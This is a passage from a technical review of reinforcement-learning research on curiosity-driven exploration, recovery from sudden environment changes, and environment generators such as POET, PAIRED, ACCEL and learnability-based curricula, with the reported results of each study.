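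Later methods had higher reported scores, but they often also used different learning algorithms and longer training. Taïga and colleagues tested several curiosity rewards with the same learner, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best and occasionally a random one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ε-greedy exploration did poorly, and the count-based reward from 2016 matched ICM and RND.

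That advantage did not carry over. In five of the six games classed as hard to explore, ε-greedy did about as well as the curiosity rewards, and in *Gravitar* it clearly beat them. In the easier games, ICM and RND only matched ε-greedy, and the count-based reward usually made performance worse. Taïga and colleagues had tuned every curiosity reward on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and their version of RND left out some techniques that had contributed to its original score, so better tuning might have helped. Still, the results fit their explanation that a stronger learner can solve many of these games without special exploration. Their later paper, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), suggests that even recent gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* may come more from changes in architecture than from better exploration.

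None of these games changed after training, so they don't show how the agents would handle a surprise. They do give a reason to doubt that an agent with a curiosity reward has explored more usefully than one without.

### What a systematic explorer knows

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a 5 by 5 grid to show how exploration could help an agent later. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right. Reaching the goal adds 2 to the agent's score, and each step before that subtracts 0.04. The best route runs straight along the top row and scores 1.88. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, where the best score is 1.72.

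Both of the agents they compare keep a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action a in every square s, and both update it by the same rule. They differ only in how they explore. One is ε-greedy. The other adds a bonus to each action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has taken that action in that square, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, at step 1,000, an action the agent has tried 100 times in a square gets a bonus of 0.26, and one it has tried once gets 2.63. The bonus resembles a count-based curiosity reward, except that it affects the choice of action without being added to the reward.

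Over 1,000 training episodes, both agents learned the top row perfectly. From the bottom left corner, the systematic explorer reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse on average and its results varied widely between runs, even at the best of ten settings, which made 90% of its training decisions random. Random moves rarely took it far from the start before the episode ended, so its value estimates for the lower squares stayed poor. An agent with poor estimates can walk into a wall until the 250-step limit and lose 10 points.

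A theorem about this kind of learning explains the difference. Leaving out slowly growing factors, the number of steps needed to get every value in the table right to within δ is at most about

1/(μ(1 − γ)⁵δ²) + T/(μ(1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor, T is roughly how long it takes before the agent's starting point stops mattering, and μ is the share of time the agent spends on the action and square it visits least. Both terms have μ in the denominator. If one agent gives its rarest pair one step in 500 and another gives it one in 10,000, the second may need about 20 times as much training. It can still be perfect on the route it always takes, because it gets those values right first.

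The benefit here clearly comes from breadth of experience. The update uses only the square, the action, the reward and the next square, so an agent that made the same moves on a fixed schedule would end up with the same table. Systematic exploration was a good way to cover the grid, but the drive to explore added nothing beyond the visits it produced. Two learners that explore in simple ways but update their estimates from whole episodes also beat the ε-greedy agent in the test, although the systematic explorer did best.

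A new starting square is also a mild surprise, because the agent could have visited it in training. Jiang and colleagues ran a harder version on a 7-by-7 grid, where a wind that was absent from training had a 40 percent chance of blowing the agent two squares off course. The systematic explorer again did best. The wind did change the rules, but an agent that knows the way to the goal from every square can recover when it is pushed off its route. That knowledge would not have helped if the wind had instead reversed the agent's left and right moves.

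### Game levels the agent has never seen

The larger experiments from 2023 used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. An agent typically trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then plays new ones. In *BigFish*, the agent is a fish that has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. Jiang and colleagues describe a simplified level where the nearest small fish is above the agent. An agent that learns only to swim up will die in a level where a big fish is above it. An agent that has also tried the longer way round, and has run into big fish from several directions, has come closer to learning to avoid them.

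Their method for these games, EDE, estimates uncertainty from how much several networks disagree about the value of an action, then favours uncertain actions. The games pose a version of the noisy television problem, because the agent often can't tell which level it is in. The same view can therefore lead to very different scores, and more play doesn't remove that uncertainty. Methods that pursued all uncertainty were competitive on Atari but did worse than a plain learner on Procgen. EDE separates out the uncertainty that more data could reduce, and it achieved almost three times the median score of the learner it was built on.

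Jiang and colleagues also replaced the exploration method in a Rainbow agent with EDE and tested it on Crafter, the survival game from the comparison with children. The agent's score after a million steps rose from 4.3 to 11.7 percent, close to the 12.1 percent of a specialised agent with far more parameters. This is good evidence that exploration can help agents learn varied worlds quickly. But on Procgen, EDE took about 2.4 times as long to run as its base learner, and the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels.

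Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, found a different use for exploration. To show how thoroughly an agent can memorise, they first trained one with a memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal it could not see. It solved 85 percent of them, presumably by bumping into walls until it recognised the maze and then following a learned route. In new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

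An agent trained only to explore has much less to memorise. Zisselman and colleagues rewarded one for reaching views unlike those it had already seen in the same episode:

i = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where sₖ is the kth most similar earlier view. When it moved from 200 training mazes to new ones, its exploration score dropped by only 1.7 percent. The score of an agent trained to reach the goal dropped by 38.8 percent. In two other games, *Jumper* and *Miner*, the explorer's drop was also about a third of the goal-seeker's.

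Their program, ExpGen, therefore keeps the explorer as a fallback. Ten networks trained to seek the goal each propose a move. If enough of them agree, the agent makes that move. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a small, random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where the networks agree again. ExpGen solved 83 percent of new mazes, compared with 56 percent for the standard learner PPO and 66 percent for LEEP, an earlier method that makes nearly random moves when its networks disagree. In *Heist*, where the player collects keys to open locks, ExpGen solved 74 percent of levels, compared with 24 percent for PPO and 45 percent for LEEP.

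ExpGen had a higher average score than LEEP in 15 of the 16 games. Since both methods use several networks and explore when unsure, learned exploration seems to work better than random moves. A single agent that received the exploration reward and the ordinary reward together did worse than ExpGen, which suggests that exploration helped mainly as a separate skill that the agent could use when it was unsure.

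ExpGen did not help in every game. In *BigFish* it scored 6.0, while IDAAC, a method that trains agents to ignore irrelevant details, scored 18.5. In *Plunder* and *Leaper*, ExpGen's average was below that of plain PPO. Visiting everywhere makes more sense for an agent lost in a maze than for one among predators. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration during use needs some safeguard where a wrong action could be disastrous.

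### Five sudden changes

New levels from a familiar generator are still a known kind of challenge. *Is Exploration All You Need* goes further by training agents in one fixed world and then changing it without notice. It compares plain PPO with ten exploration methods added to PPO. Four of the five changes are in small grid worlds: a different key opens the door, harmless lava becomes deadly, deadly lava becomes harmless, and lava appears in a layout that had only simple obstacles. The fifth doubles the thigh length of a simulated walking robot from 15 to 30 centimetres.

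The table gives the average steps to recovery, in millions, for some of the methods. It leaves out the change to harmless lava. The percentages are the share of runs that recovered at all after lava became deadly.

| Method | What it adds to PPO | New key | Deadly lava | Lava appears | Longer thighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | Nothing | 1.50 | 2.56 (60%) | 0.65 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | Noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 (80%) | 0.59 | 1.69 |
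| RE3 | Reward for states unlike others visited | 1.21 | 0.90 (20%) | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| RND | Reward for error in copying a random network | 1.23 | 4.64 (30%) | 0.53 | 2.81 |
| ICM | Reward for prediction error | 1.57 | 7.58 (30%) | 0.77 | 4.18 |
| DIAYN | Reward for behaving in distinguishable ways | 1.52 | 3.65 (30%) | 0.54 | 1.66 |

*Is Exploration All You Need* concludes that randomness, as in NoisyNets, and an explicit push toward diverse experience, as in RE3, helped most consistently. Methods that pursue a separate objective, particularly ICM, tended to recover slowly. ICM recovered no faster than plain PPO after any of the five changes.

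The recovery times overstate the case for diversity because they include only runs that recovered. RE3 has the best time after lava became deadly, but only one of its five runs recovered, compared with three of five for plain PPO. On the combined score, which averages performance before and after the change, NoisyNets got 0.84 for the lava change, PPO 0.74, RE3 0.68 and ICM 0.54. Across all five changes, the ten exploration methods averaged higher than plain PPO on this score in 24 of 50 comparisons, so adding one chosen at random would have been about as likely to hurt as to help. Many of the differences are small next to the variation between runs.

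NoisyNets beat plain PPO on four of the five changes, but it doesn't seek novelty. It adds a learned amount of noise to the network's weights, so the agent's behaviour varies without any reward for the unfamiliar. *Is Exploration All You Need* suggests that weights trained this way fit the original task less tightly, so they are easier to change. If so, the benefit comes from the state of the network as well as from what the agent has seen. Taïga and colleagues also found NoisyNets the most consistent method across their Atari games, though it did little in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

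*Is Exploration All You Need* attributes ICM's slow recovery to its remedy for the noisy television. It argues that because ICM tracks the effects of the agent's own actions, it is less likely to detect changes in the world that the agent did not cause. This is plausible for a change in the scenery, but less so for these tests. When a different key opens the door, the result of the agent's own action changes, so ICM's prediction error should rise as soon as the old key fails. Nobody has yet checked this explanation by repeating the test with prediction error on ordinary features.

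Making the lava harmless opens a shortcut. Curiosity should have its clearest advantage here, because the old route still works. Balloch, Kim and colleagues (2022) had warned in *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on prediction error might find such a shortcut slowly or never. In the later experiment, ICM, NoisyNets and two other methods failed to find it consistently, while RE3, DIAYN and a method called RIDE did well.

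Recovery times are almost useless for this change because an agent that ignores the shortcut can seem to recover instantly. Six of the eleven agents, including plain PPO, have an identical time of 20,500 steps with no variation, presumably because that was the first measurement and they were already performing near their maximum. The experimenters had also switched off the usual decline of exploration over training, and they believe most or all of the agents might otherwise have missed the shortcut. Curiosity can reveal an improvement only if it remains active after the agent has become competent, even when further exploration seems unnecessary.

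*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* describes another way to find the shortcut. Its agent, WorldCloner, learns explicit rules about what each action does, revises a rule when an observation contradicts it, and practises in a simulation based on the revised rules. It adapted to the harmless lava faster than PPO did. DreamerV2, which also practises in a learned simulation but represents it in a neural network, never found the shortcut, though it was the fastest of the three to adapt to the new key.

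### Do fast learners recover slowly?

In the grid worlds, *Is Exploration All You Need* reports that methods quick to learn the original task tended to recover slowly. NoisyNets was among the slowest to learn the original task, at 2.45 million steps, and the fastest to recover with the new key. ICM learned in only 2.12 million steps but was among the slowest to recover.

The pattern is loose, though. REVD, a diversity method, learned the original task exactly as fast as ICM but recovered from the new key in 1.27 million steps, compared with 1.57 million for ICM. Much of the trend for the new key seems to come from NoisyNets alone.

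The walking robot showed the opposite relationship. DIAYN and NoisyNets learned to walk fastest and also recovered fastest when the robot's thighs were lengthened. The paper's explanation is that learning to walk is largely learning how effort at a joint produces movement, which remains useful when the legs grow. When a key stops working, by contrast, the agent has to abandon what it learned. The explanation makes sense, but it rests on a single change to one simulated body. A broken motor, for instance, might make the old knowledge misleading, as the new key did.

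### Twenty-four kinds of motivation in one learner

In the PPO experiments, curiosity can help in three ways at once, because it affects what the agent sees before the change, how fixed its network becomes and how it searches afterwards. Keller and colleagues isolate the first effect. They use DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policies in imagined episodes inside that model. During the first phase, the agent explores only for an intrinsic reward, one it generates itself. This reward never adjusts the world model directly, so it can improve the model only by changing the data the agent collects.

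Keller and colleagues compare 24 intrinsic rewards in three families. Nine are curiosity rewards, based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four are entropy rewards, which encourage the agent to spread its visits over many different states. The other eleven are competency rewards, given for reliably controlling what happens or for skills that an observer could tell apart. A control agent takes random actions. They also vary how the model learns to represent what it observes, for example by reconstructing each image or by predicting features of the next one.

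The zero-shot test measures whether the model is good enough to train a policy for a task that the agent never pursued. The policy trains only on experience simulated by the model. The agent's records of its exploration are labelled with the task's rewards, which specify the task. On 25 simulated movement tasks, after a million steps of exploration, many of the intrinsic rewards led to policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task itself.

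The results were much worse in Craftax Classic, a fast version of Crafter that the agents played from images. After five million steps, the best method reached 51 percent of the score of an agent trained on the task. Simple prediction error did well, but many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random actions on the movement tasks gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency rewards work less well with images because the statistical estimates they depend on are harder to make. Craftax also requires long chains of steps, and an agent that never completes the early ones gathers no data on the later ones.

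Curiosity rewards did better in tests of transfer. Agents explored a world designed for making a simulated body stand, and the program then trained policies for walking and running in the resulting models. Curiosity rewards produced the most useful models overall, and the best of them led to better walking and running than data from an agent that had practised standing. When the agents used camera images, competency rewards did much worse. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm explored a scene where the original task was to move a kettle. RND led to success with the microwave every time, but no method solved the hinged cabinet, and only one managed the bottom burner, in 20 percent of attempts.

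To test few-shot adaptation, Keller and colleagues discarded the policies, kept the world model and its data, and trained a new policy on the task. In Craftax, the best method was Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of training on the task, its agent scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score.

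That is 2.6 million fewer steps, but the agent had already explored for five million. For a single task, starting from scratch would have taken fewer steps overall. If a second task brought a similar reduction, the two together would save slightly more steps than the exploration took. Curiosity may therefore make sense for a robot that will face many tasks in one building, or whenever exploration takes few resources and practice on the real task takes many.

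Elaborate rewards did not reliably beat simple ones. Averaged over nine adaptation tests, simple prediction error gained 17.7 points over starting from scratch, where 100 points is the score of an agent trained on the task. ICM gained 12.8, disagreement 19.8, RND 20.1 and Never Give Up 23.8. Proto-RL, an entropy reward, gained 25.8, but another entropy reward lost 1.7. Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall, but they compare the families using only the top four methods in each, which they picked from the same results. The individual method and the task seem to matter at least as much as the family.

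An earlier comparison, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (2021), had agents explore without a task and then fine-tuned them on twelve movement tasks. Keller and colleagues start with a fresh policy after exploration, so any benefit must come from the model and the stored data. Their study is therefore a cleaner test of what an agent learns about its world through curiosity, but it only gave agents new goals, while the robots' bodies and the rules of their world stayed the same.

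A fair test needs both a change the agents did not meet in training and a comparison agent with equally varied experience but no motive to explore. None of these experiments has both. *Is Exploration All You Need* and the windy grid experiment included such changes but no such comparison agent. Keller and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps and included random actions, but random actions give less varied experience than a good timetable would, and the environment never changed. Researchers could supply the missing comparison much as Liquin and Gopnik did when they showed adults the kind of evidence that children had gathered. They could record everything a curious agent encounters, train an incurious agent on the recording, and then change the environment for both. If the curious agent recovered faster when it was free to keep exploring, curiosity after the change would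 be part of the reason.

The amount of practice in the model also affects how well the agent performs and adapts. Keller and colleagues trained policies in the finished world model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before training them in the real environment. For the walking body, seen through a camera, more practice in the model improved both initial performance and later adaptation. In Craftax, it improved initial performance up to 50,000 updates but made later adaptation worse, and 500,000 updates did further damage. Keller and colleagues think the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor on the steps needed for further progress, so training a policy in it for too long tied the policy to what the agent already knew.

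## Generating training worlds that grow with the agent

A curious agent can explore only the world it is given, and a small world soon becomes entirely familiar. An environment generator supplies more worlds. For the delivery robot, the generator could be a program that builds a town from a few numbers, such as how many bridges it has and what share of its streets are closed. Researchers call each such town a level.

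The simplest way to use a generator is domain randomisation, which picks the numbers at random throughout training. Engineers also use it to train policies in simulation for physical robots. Random levels give an agent variety, but many are too easy to teach it anything and others are impossible. More selective methods choose levels that suit the agent's current ability. Random and selective methods can use the same generator, so this research comes closer than most to separating the benefit of a growing challenge from the benefit of varied experience.

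### Obstacle courses and walkers in pairs

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. A walker senses the ground with ten rangefinders and controls four joints in its hips and knees. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it must reach the end with at least 230 points. Each course has a few numeric settings, such as stump height, gap width and surface roughness.

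POET starts with an untrained walker on flat ground. It then repeats four operations, some more often than others:

1. Each walker practises on its own course. The program tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network toward the ones that scored best.
2. Courses have offspring. If a walker scores at least 200, the program can copy its course and change some of the numbers, for example by making the gaps 0.4 units wider.
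3. The program filters the new courses. It tries a walker on each one, and discards the course as too hard if the score is below 50 or too easy if it is above 300. It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones, and pairs each course it keeps with a walker.
4. Walkers transfer between courses. The program tests each walker on the others' courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

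Transfer between courses can produce a better walker for the original course. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A new course derived from the flat one added small stumps, and the walker kept stumbling there until it learned to stand up. A copy of the upright walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat course. After equal training, the upright gait scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the crouch.

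The researchers used control runs to test whether this roundabout process was necessary. They trained new walkers directly on five difficult courses that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best scores ranged from 14 to 40. The walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. In another control, walkers started on flat ground and met obstacles that grew step by step toward those of the target course. With as much training as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors, they often solved the easiest class of target but not the harder ones. When the researchers switched off transfer, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

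These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the targets were courses it had already generated and solved. Nobody gave it a difficult course chosen in advance, and the paper acknowledges that POET isn't guaranteed to reach one. The controls also kept the preference for novel courses, so they don't show how much that preference contributed.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed both the courses and the way the program measures novelty. A small neural network now draws the ground, so the program can produce almost any landscape, not just stumps, gaps and steps of fixed shapes. The program compares two landscapes by ranking the walkers on each. Suppose walker A is fastest on flat ground and walker C, which wastes energy by lifting one leg high, is slowest. On a course full of tall stumps, C may come first and A last. Because the ranking changed, the program counts the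 course as a new kind of challenge, and the designer doesn't have to list which features of the ground matter. On the original courses, this measure required about 82 percent more computation than the hand-written one to produce the same diversity and difficulty.

The original POET largely stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 rounds, because it ran out of combinations of its few obstacles. Enhanced POET was still producing them at 60,000 rounds. Direct training and training on gradually harder terrain again did much worse than POET on the courses it created in the middle and late parts of its run, even with equal computation and a second learning algorithm.

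None of this shows that the walkers can handle unseen terrain. Wang and colleagues tested each walker on the first 80 courses from one run and found no generalists. Walkers had limited success even on courses created before their own, which were often easier. POET also stores the random seed of each course, so a walker practises on the same stumps in the same places. One of these specialists might suit a new course, much as one gait in a repertoire might suit a broken leg, but someone would have to find it by trial.

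### Regret as a guide to difficulty

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points make sense only for this walker. A more general method needs a measure of difficulty that works in any world. The agent's score alone won't do, because a generator that looks for low scores will build towns where every route to the customer is blocked. Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy on the same level:

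Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, U is the total reward, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy for that level. If every route is blocked, even the best policy delivers nothing, so regret is zero. Regret is also zero in a town the agent has mastered. A generator that selects for high regret therefore produces towns where the agent fails but could do better.

Suppose the generator can build only two towns, one dry and one flooded, and the robot can't tell them apart when it chooses a route. It has two policies, a fast route along the river and a careful one over the hill. The table shows how many parcels it delivers with each policy in each town.

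| Policy | Dry town (best possible 100) | Flooded town (best possible 20) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100, regret 0 | 0, regret 20 | 20 |
| Careful | 40, regret 60 | 20, regret 0 | 60 |

A robot that only wants to avoid the worst outcome picks the careful route, because it always delivers at least 20 parcels. A robot that instead makes its largest regret as small as possible, a rule called minimax regret, picks the fast route. If the robot may choose at random, it can do better by taking the fast route 75 percent of the time. Its average regret is then 0.25 × 60 = 15 in the dry town and 0.75 × 20 = 15 in the flooded one. The generator's best reply is to flood the town 75 percent of the time, which makes both routes equally good. Neither side then gains by changing its strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

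*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proved that when this kind of game reaches equilibrium, the agent has a minimax-regret policy. The paper also showed when such a policy succeeds on every solvable level, meaning every level where success is possible. Suppose every success scores between 90 and 100, every failure scores between 0 and 10, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is never more than 10. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 80 there, so minimax regret rules it out, however rare that level is.

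This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only levels the generator can build. A generator that varies only bridges and road closures never builds a town with a shared parcel locker, so the robot's regret in such a town isn't counted. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) say in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that their methods can't be expected to produce robust policies if the adjustable features don't match the world where the agent will work. They add that training isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

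### Three ways to find high-regret levels

Calculating regret requires the best possible score on each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. A neural network designs a level and both agents try it. The network's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average. It earns no reward for an impossible level, since both agents fail. If agents score higher for faster solutions, its reward is highest for the easiest level that the second agent can solve and the first can't, so it has to design harder levels as the first agent improves.

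The researchers tested this in small mazes where the agent sees only nearby squares. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and another maze in 18 percent. Agents trained on randomly placed blocks solved neither. Agents trained on mazes generated only to make them fail solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of attempts and never solved the other maze. Random blocks rarely form long corridors, so random placement would almost never produce mazes like these.

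Prioritised level replay generates levels at random rather than using a network to design them. It estimates the agent's regret on each level and keeps those with the highest estimates for further practice. Jiang and colleagues used the theory to find an odd improvement. They trained the agent only on the levels that had been kept, and used new random levels only to estimate regret. With the same number of policy updates, this robust version did better in unfamiliar mazes than either the earlier version or plain randomisation. Both versions of replay did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion.

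*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) adds mutation, as in POET. Its method, ACCEL, makes small changes to levels with high regret and keeps the results if their regret is also high. It begins with empty rooms, and the mazes quickly become complicated. Unlike POET, it trains one agent for all levels. In mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's agents reached the goal in 53 percent of attempts. Agents trained with replay reached it in 25 percent, while those trained with randomisation or PAIRED failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, a rule that works in mazes of any size if all the walls are connected.

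The paper's experiments with POET's two-legged walker show the limits of such generalisation more clearly. The generator could vary stumps, gaps and roughness, but not stairs. The table gives the average share of test courses the walkers solved.

| Obstacle | In the generator? | Prioritised replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | Yes | 4% | 44% |
| Gaps | Yes | 20% | 61% |
| Rough ground | Yes | 23% | 73% |
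| Stairs | No | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL was again the best method on stairs, so some of its advantage carried over to an obstacle the generator couldn't build. But most of its walkers' attempts still failed. Stairs may also be harder than the other obstacles, so the drop in success may not be due to unfamiliarity alone.

ACCEL's single walker also had a low success rate on six very hard courses modelled on ones that POET had solved, though nine of the ten training runs solved at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because POET's specialists practised on one fixed version of each course while ACCEL's walkers faced different versions. A generalist is the safer choice for an unexpected change because nobody knows in advance which specialist would suit it.

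### How regret can mislead

A common estimate of regret is the highest score the agent has achieved on a level minus the score its network predicts. Suppose the robot always delivers its parcel in a certain town, for a score of 1, but its network predicts only 0.6. Its true regret is zero, but the estimate is 0.4, so the program keeps sending the robot back to a town it has mastered.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that this happens in practice. They collected 2,500 levels for a simulated robot that steers by laser readings, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. The estimate above was unrelated to how much the robot could still learn from a level, and rose slightly with the robot's success rate. Another common estimate was only weakly related to how much the robot could learn. The researchers suspect that the network predicts scores poorly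 because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. True regret worked well in settings where they could calculate it.

They instead measure learnability directly. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This is 0 for a level the agent always or never solves, 0.09 for one it solves 90 percent of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, for one it solves half the time. The factor p is the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. By default, the program tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and splits training equally between those and new random levels. It refreshes the selection as the agent improves.

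This simple method beat randomisation, replay and ACCEL in all four domains tested. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the same score, while *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims for better estimates of regret.

A generator can choose poor training environments even when it measures regret exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze where the goal is at the left or right end and the agent cannot tell which. The right choice gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives -1. An agent that guesses averages 0, so its regret is 1, and practice cannot reduce it. Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 0.9. Even an untrained agent has a regret of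 at most 0.9 in these. A generator that maximises regret will therefore keep producing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

The T-maze poses the same problem for a generator as television static does for a curious agent, because in both cases random outcomes look like something to learn. Scoring levels by learnability doesn't solve this, since an agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives the T-maze the highest possible score. Rutherford and colleagues' method at least keeps half its training on random levels. Beukman and colleagues instead fix the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise on the worst levels, then repeat the regret game on the remaining levels. Their algorithm kept learning where ordinary regret-based training stalled. It requires the agent to recognise which situations can't arise on the worst levels, and they present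 it as a proof of concept.

Seeking high regret has a further advantage when an agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 training towns the customer lives behind the only blue door. The robot may learn to deliver to blue doors and ignore the address. If the towns are chosen at random, it misdelivers only about one parcel in 1,000, so training does little to correct the mistake. But in the other town its regret is the full value of the delivery, so a regret-seeking generator would choose that town repeatedly.

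*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses this kind of error. It proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its average reward is close to the maximum, but not when its largest regret is close to the minimum. In its grid-world experiments, randomisation produced the error. Replay and ACCEL resisted it better but did not always find the ideal policy. Replay can repeat an exceptional level only after finding it at random, whereas ACCEL can also create one by editing. Neither method can help if the generator always puts the customer behind a blue door.

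### Growing challenge or plain variety?

The maze and obstacle course results are good evidence that choosing levels can work better than sampling them at random. In most of these comparisons, both methods used the same generator, so the range of possible levels was the same. The benefit seems largest when most random levels are useless. When the walking task had eight adjustable features, many random courses were so hard that agents trained on them learned to avoid falling but made little progress.

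The advantage shrinks or disappears where random levels are already useful. Jiang and colleagues trained agents to drive around computer-generated tracks and tested them on 20 copies of Formula One circuits, which were too intricate for the track generator to produce. Training on random tracks produced moderately good drivers, because those tracks sometimes contain hairpin bends. Robust replay did significantly better, but PAIRED did worse. Its generator learned to produce simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent, which left the first agent with less useful experience than random tracks would have given it.

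These methods use extra trials to measure levels, so claims that they were compared using equal computation need care. The ACCEL experiments matched the number of policy updates, not total simulator steps. Rutherford and colleagues report that the strict version of replay needs twice as many steps as their own method, and the strict version of ACCEL three times as many. In two of the four domains, they reduced the number of updates for their own method so that it took no more computing time than ACCEL. In a version of the navigation task with several robots, selecting levels for learnability did better than randomisation, but the leading regret-based methods did not. A well-chosen curriculum therefore seems to add some benefit beyond variety, but the success of several published curricula comes more from variety than their theory suggests.

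This still isn't evidence that novelty itself helps. Neither selecting for learnability nor ACCEL rewards a level for being new. POET does favor novelty, but ACCEL produced courses about as difficult with less than 0.5 percent as many simulated steps. These methods all have the agent practice at the edge of its ability. To find out whether the order of levels also matters, researchers could record every level from a successful curriculum and train a new agent on them in shuffled order. If the new agent did as well, the benefit would come from the choice of levels rather than their gradual growth.

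### From mazes to millions of games

DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its simulated 3D world, XLand, combines landscapes, objects, other players and goals into games, such as keeping a purple ball out of an opponent's sight. A program chose games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. After five generations of training, each agent in the last one had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. These agents earned at least some reward in every computer-generated game held back for testing, except a few that were impossible even for a person. They could also take part in hand-written games they hadn't trained on, including hide and seek.

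Earning some reward is an easy standard to meet, and the held-out games combined the same kinds of objects and goals as the training games. The agents often seemed to change things around them until they reached a state that counted as success. This can be sensible in an unfamiliar simulated game, but it could be dangerous for a robot among fragile objects.

AdA, the successor that Hughes and colleagues judged to be open-ended for about a month, also had to cope with hidden rules. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), touching one object with another might turn both into a third, and the agent had to discover which combinations made the object it needed. It got several attempts at each task and remembered earlier ones, but its network didn't change. On held-out tasks it improved over a handful of attempts, roughly as fast as human players, so it was adapting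 to each task as well as generalising zero-shot.

The researchers also tested two curricula, one based on prioritised replay, against uniform random sampling from the same enormous range of tasks, and both curricula clearly did better. But AdA's success depended partly on a large network with a long memory, so it doesn't show that a curriculum alone would produce such an agent. Lehman and colleagues' objection to meta-learning applies too, because AdA spent its whole training discovering hidden rules of this kind.

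*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar approach to a two-dimensional world of wheels, motors, thrusters and hinged shapes. It trained an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated tasks, selected by learnability. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching any red ones, but the agent may have to drive a car in one task and swing an arm in another. The trained agent could solve some human-designed tasks without further training. When trained further on a chosen task, it did much better than an agent that started from scratch, and it solved some tasks that the other agent never learned. Like curious exploration before a task is known, the earlier training is useful mainly to someone who expects many new tasks.

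### Can a generator go beyond its designer's list?

However many levels these generators can build, a person decided what could vary. Adding stairs to a generator makes stairs a known risk, but other features will still be missing. Environment generators therefore seem to fall on the anticipate-and-train side of Lehman and colleagues' distinction, even though they select individual levels without human help. For example, *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills* (2022) tested six-legged walkers on 32 terrains from a separate run of Enhanced POET. The terrains were new to every walker, but they came from the same kind of generator.

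The limit affects learning as well as testing. In *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder (2022) argues that a system that adapts both agents and levels will still plateau once the agent can solve everything in the range people specified. One remedy is to let the generator vary more. For two-player games, Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, chooses an opponent together with each level. Enhanced POET's neural network can generate landscapes nobody imagined, but it can't turn an obstacle course into a game with keys or change the walker's task.

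Computer code is far less restrictive. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a language model propose a task and write its program, including the physics scene and the test of success. A language model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones, and a learning algorithm then trains an agent on it. The system can invent a task with moving platforms or a room to tidy, even if no one has made platforms or rooms adjustable. For the delivery robot, it could in principle write a town with shared parcel lockers.

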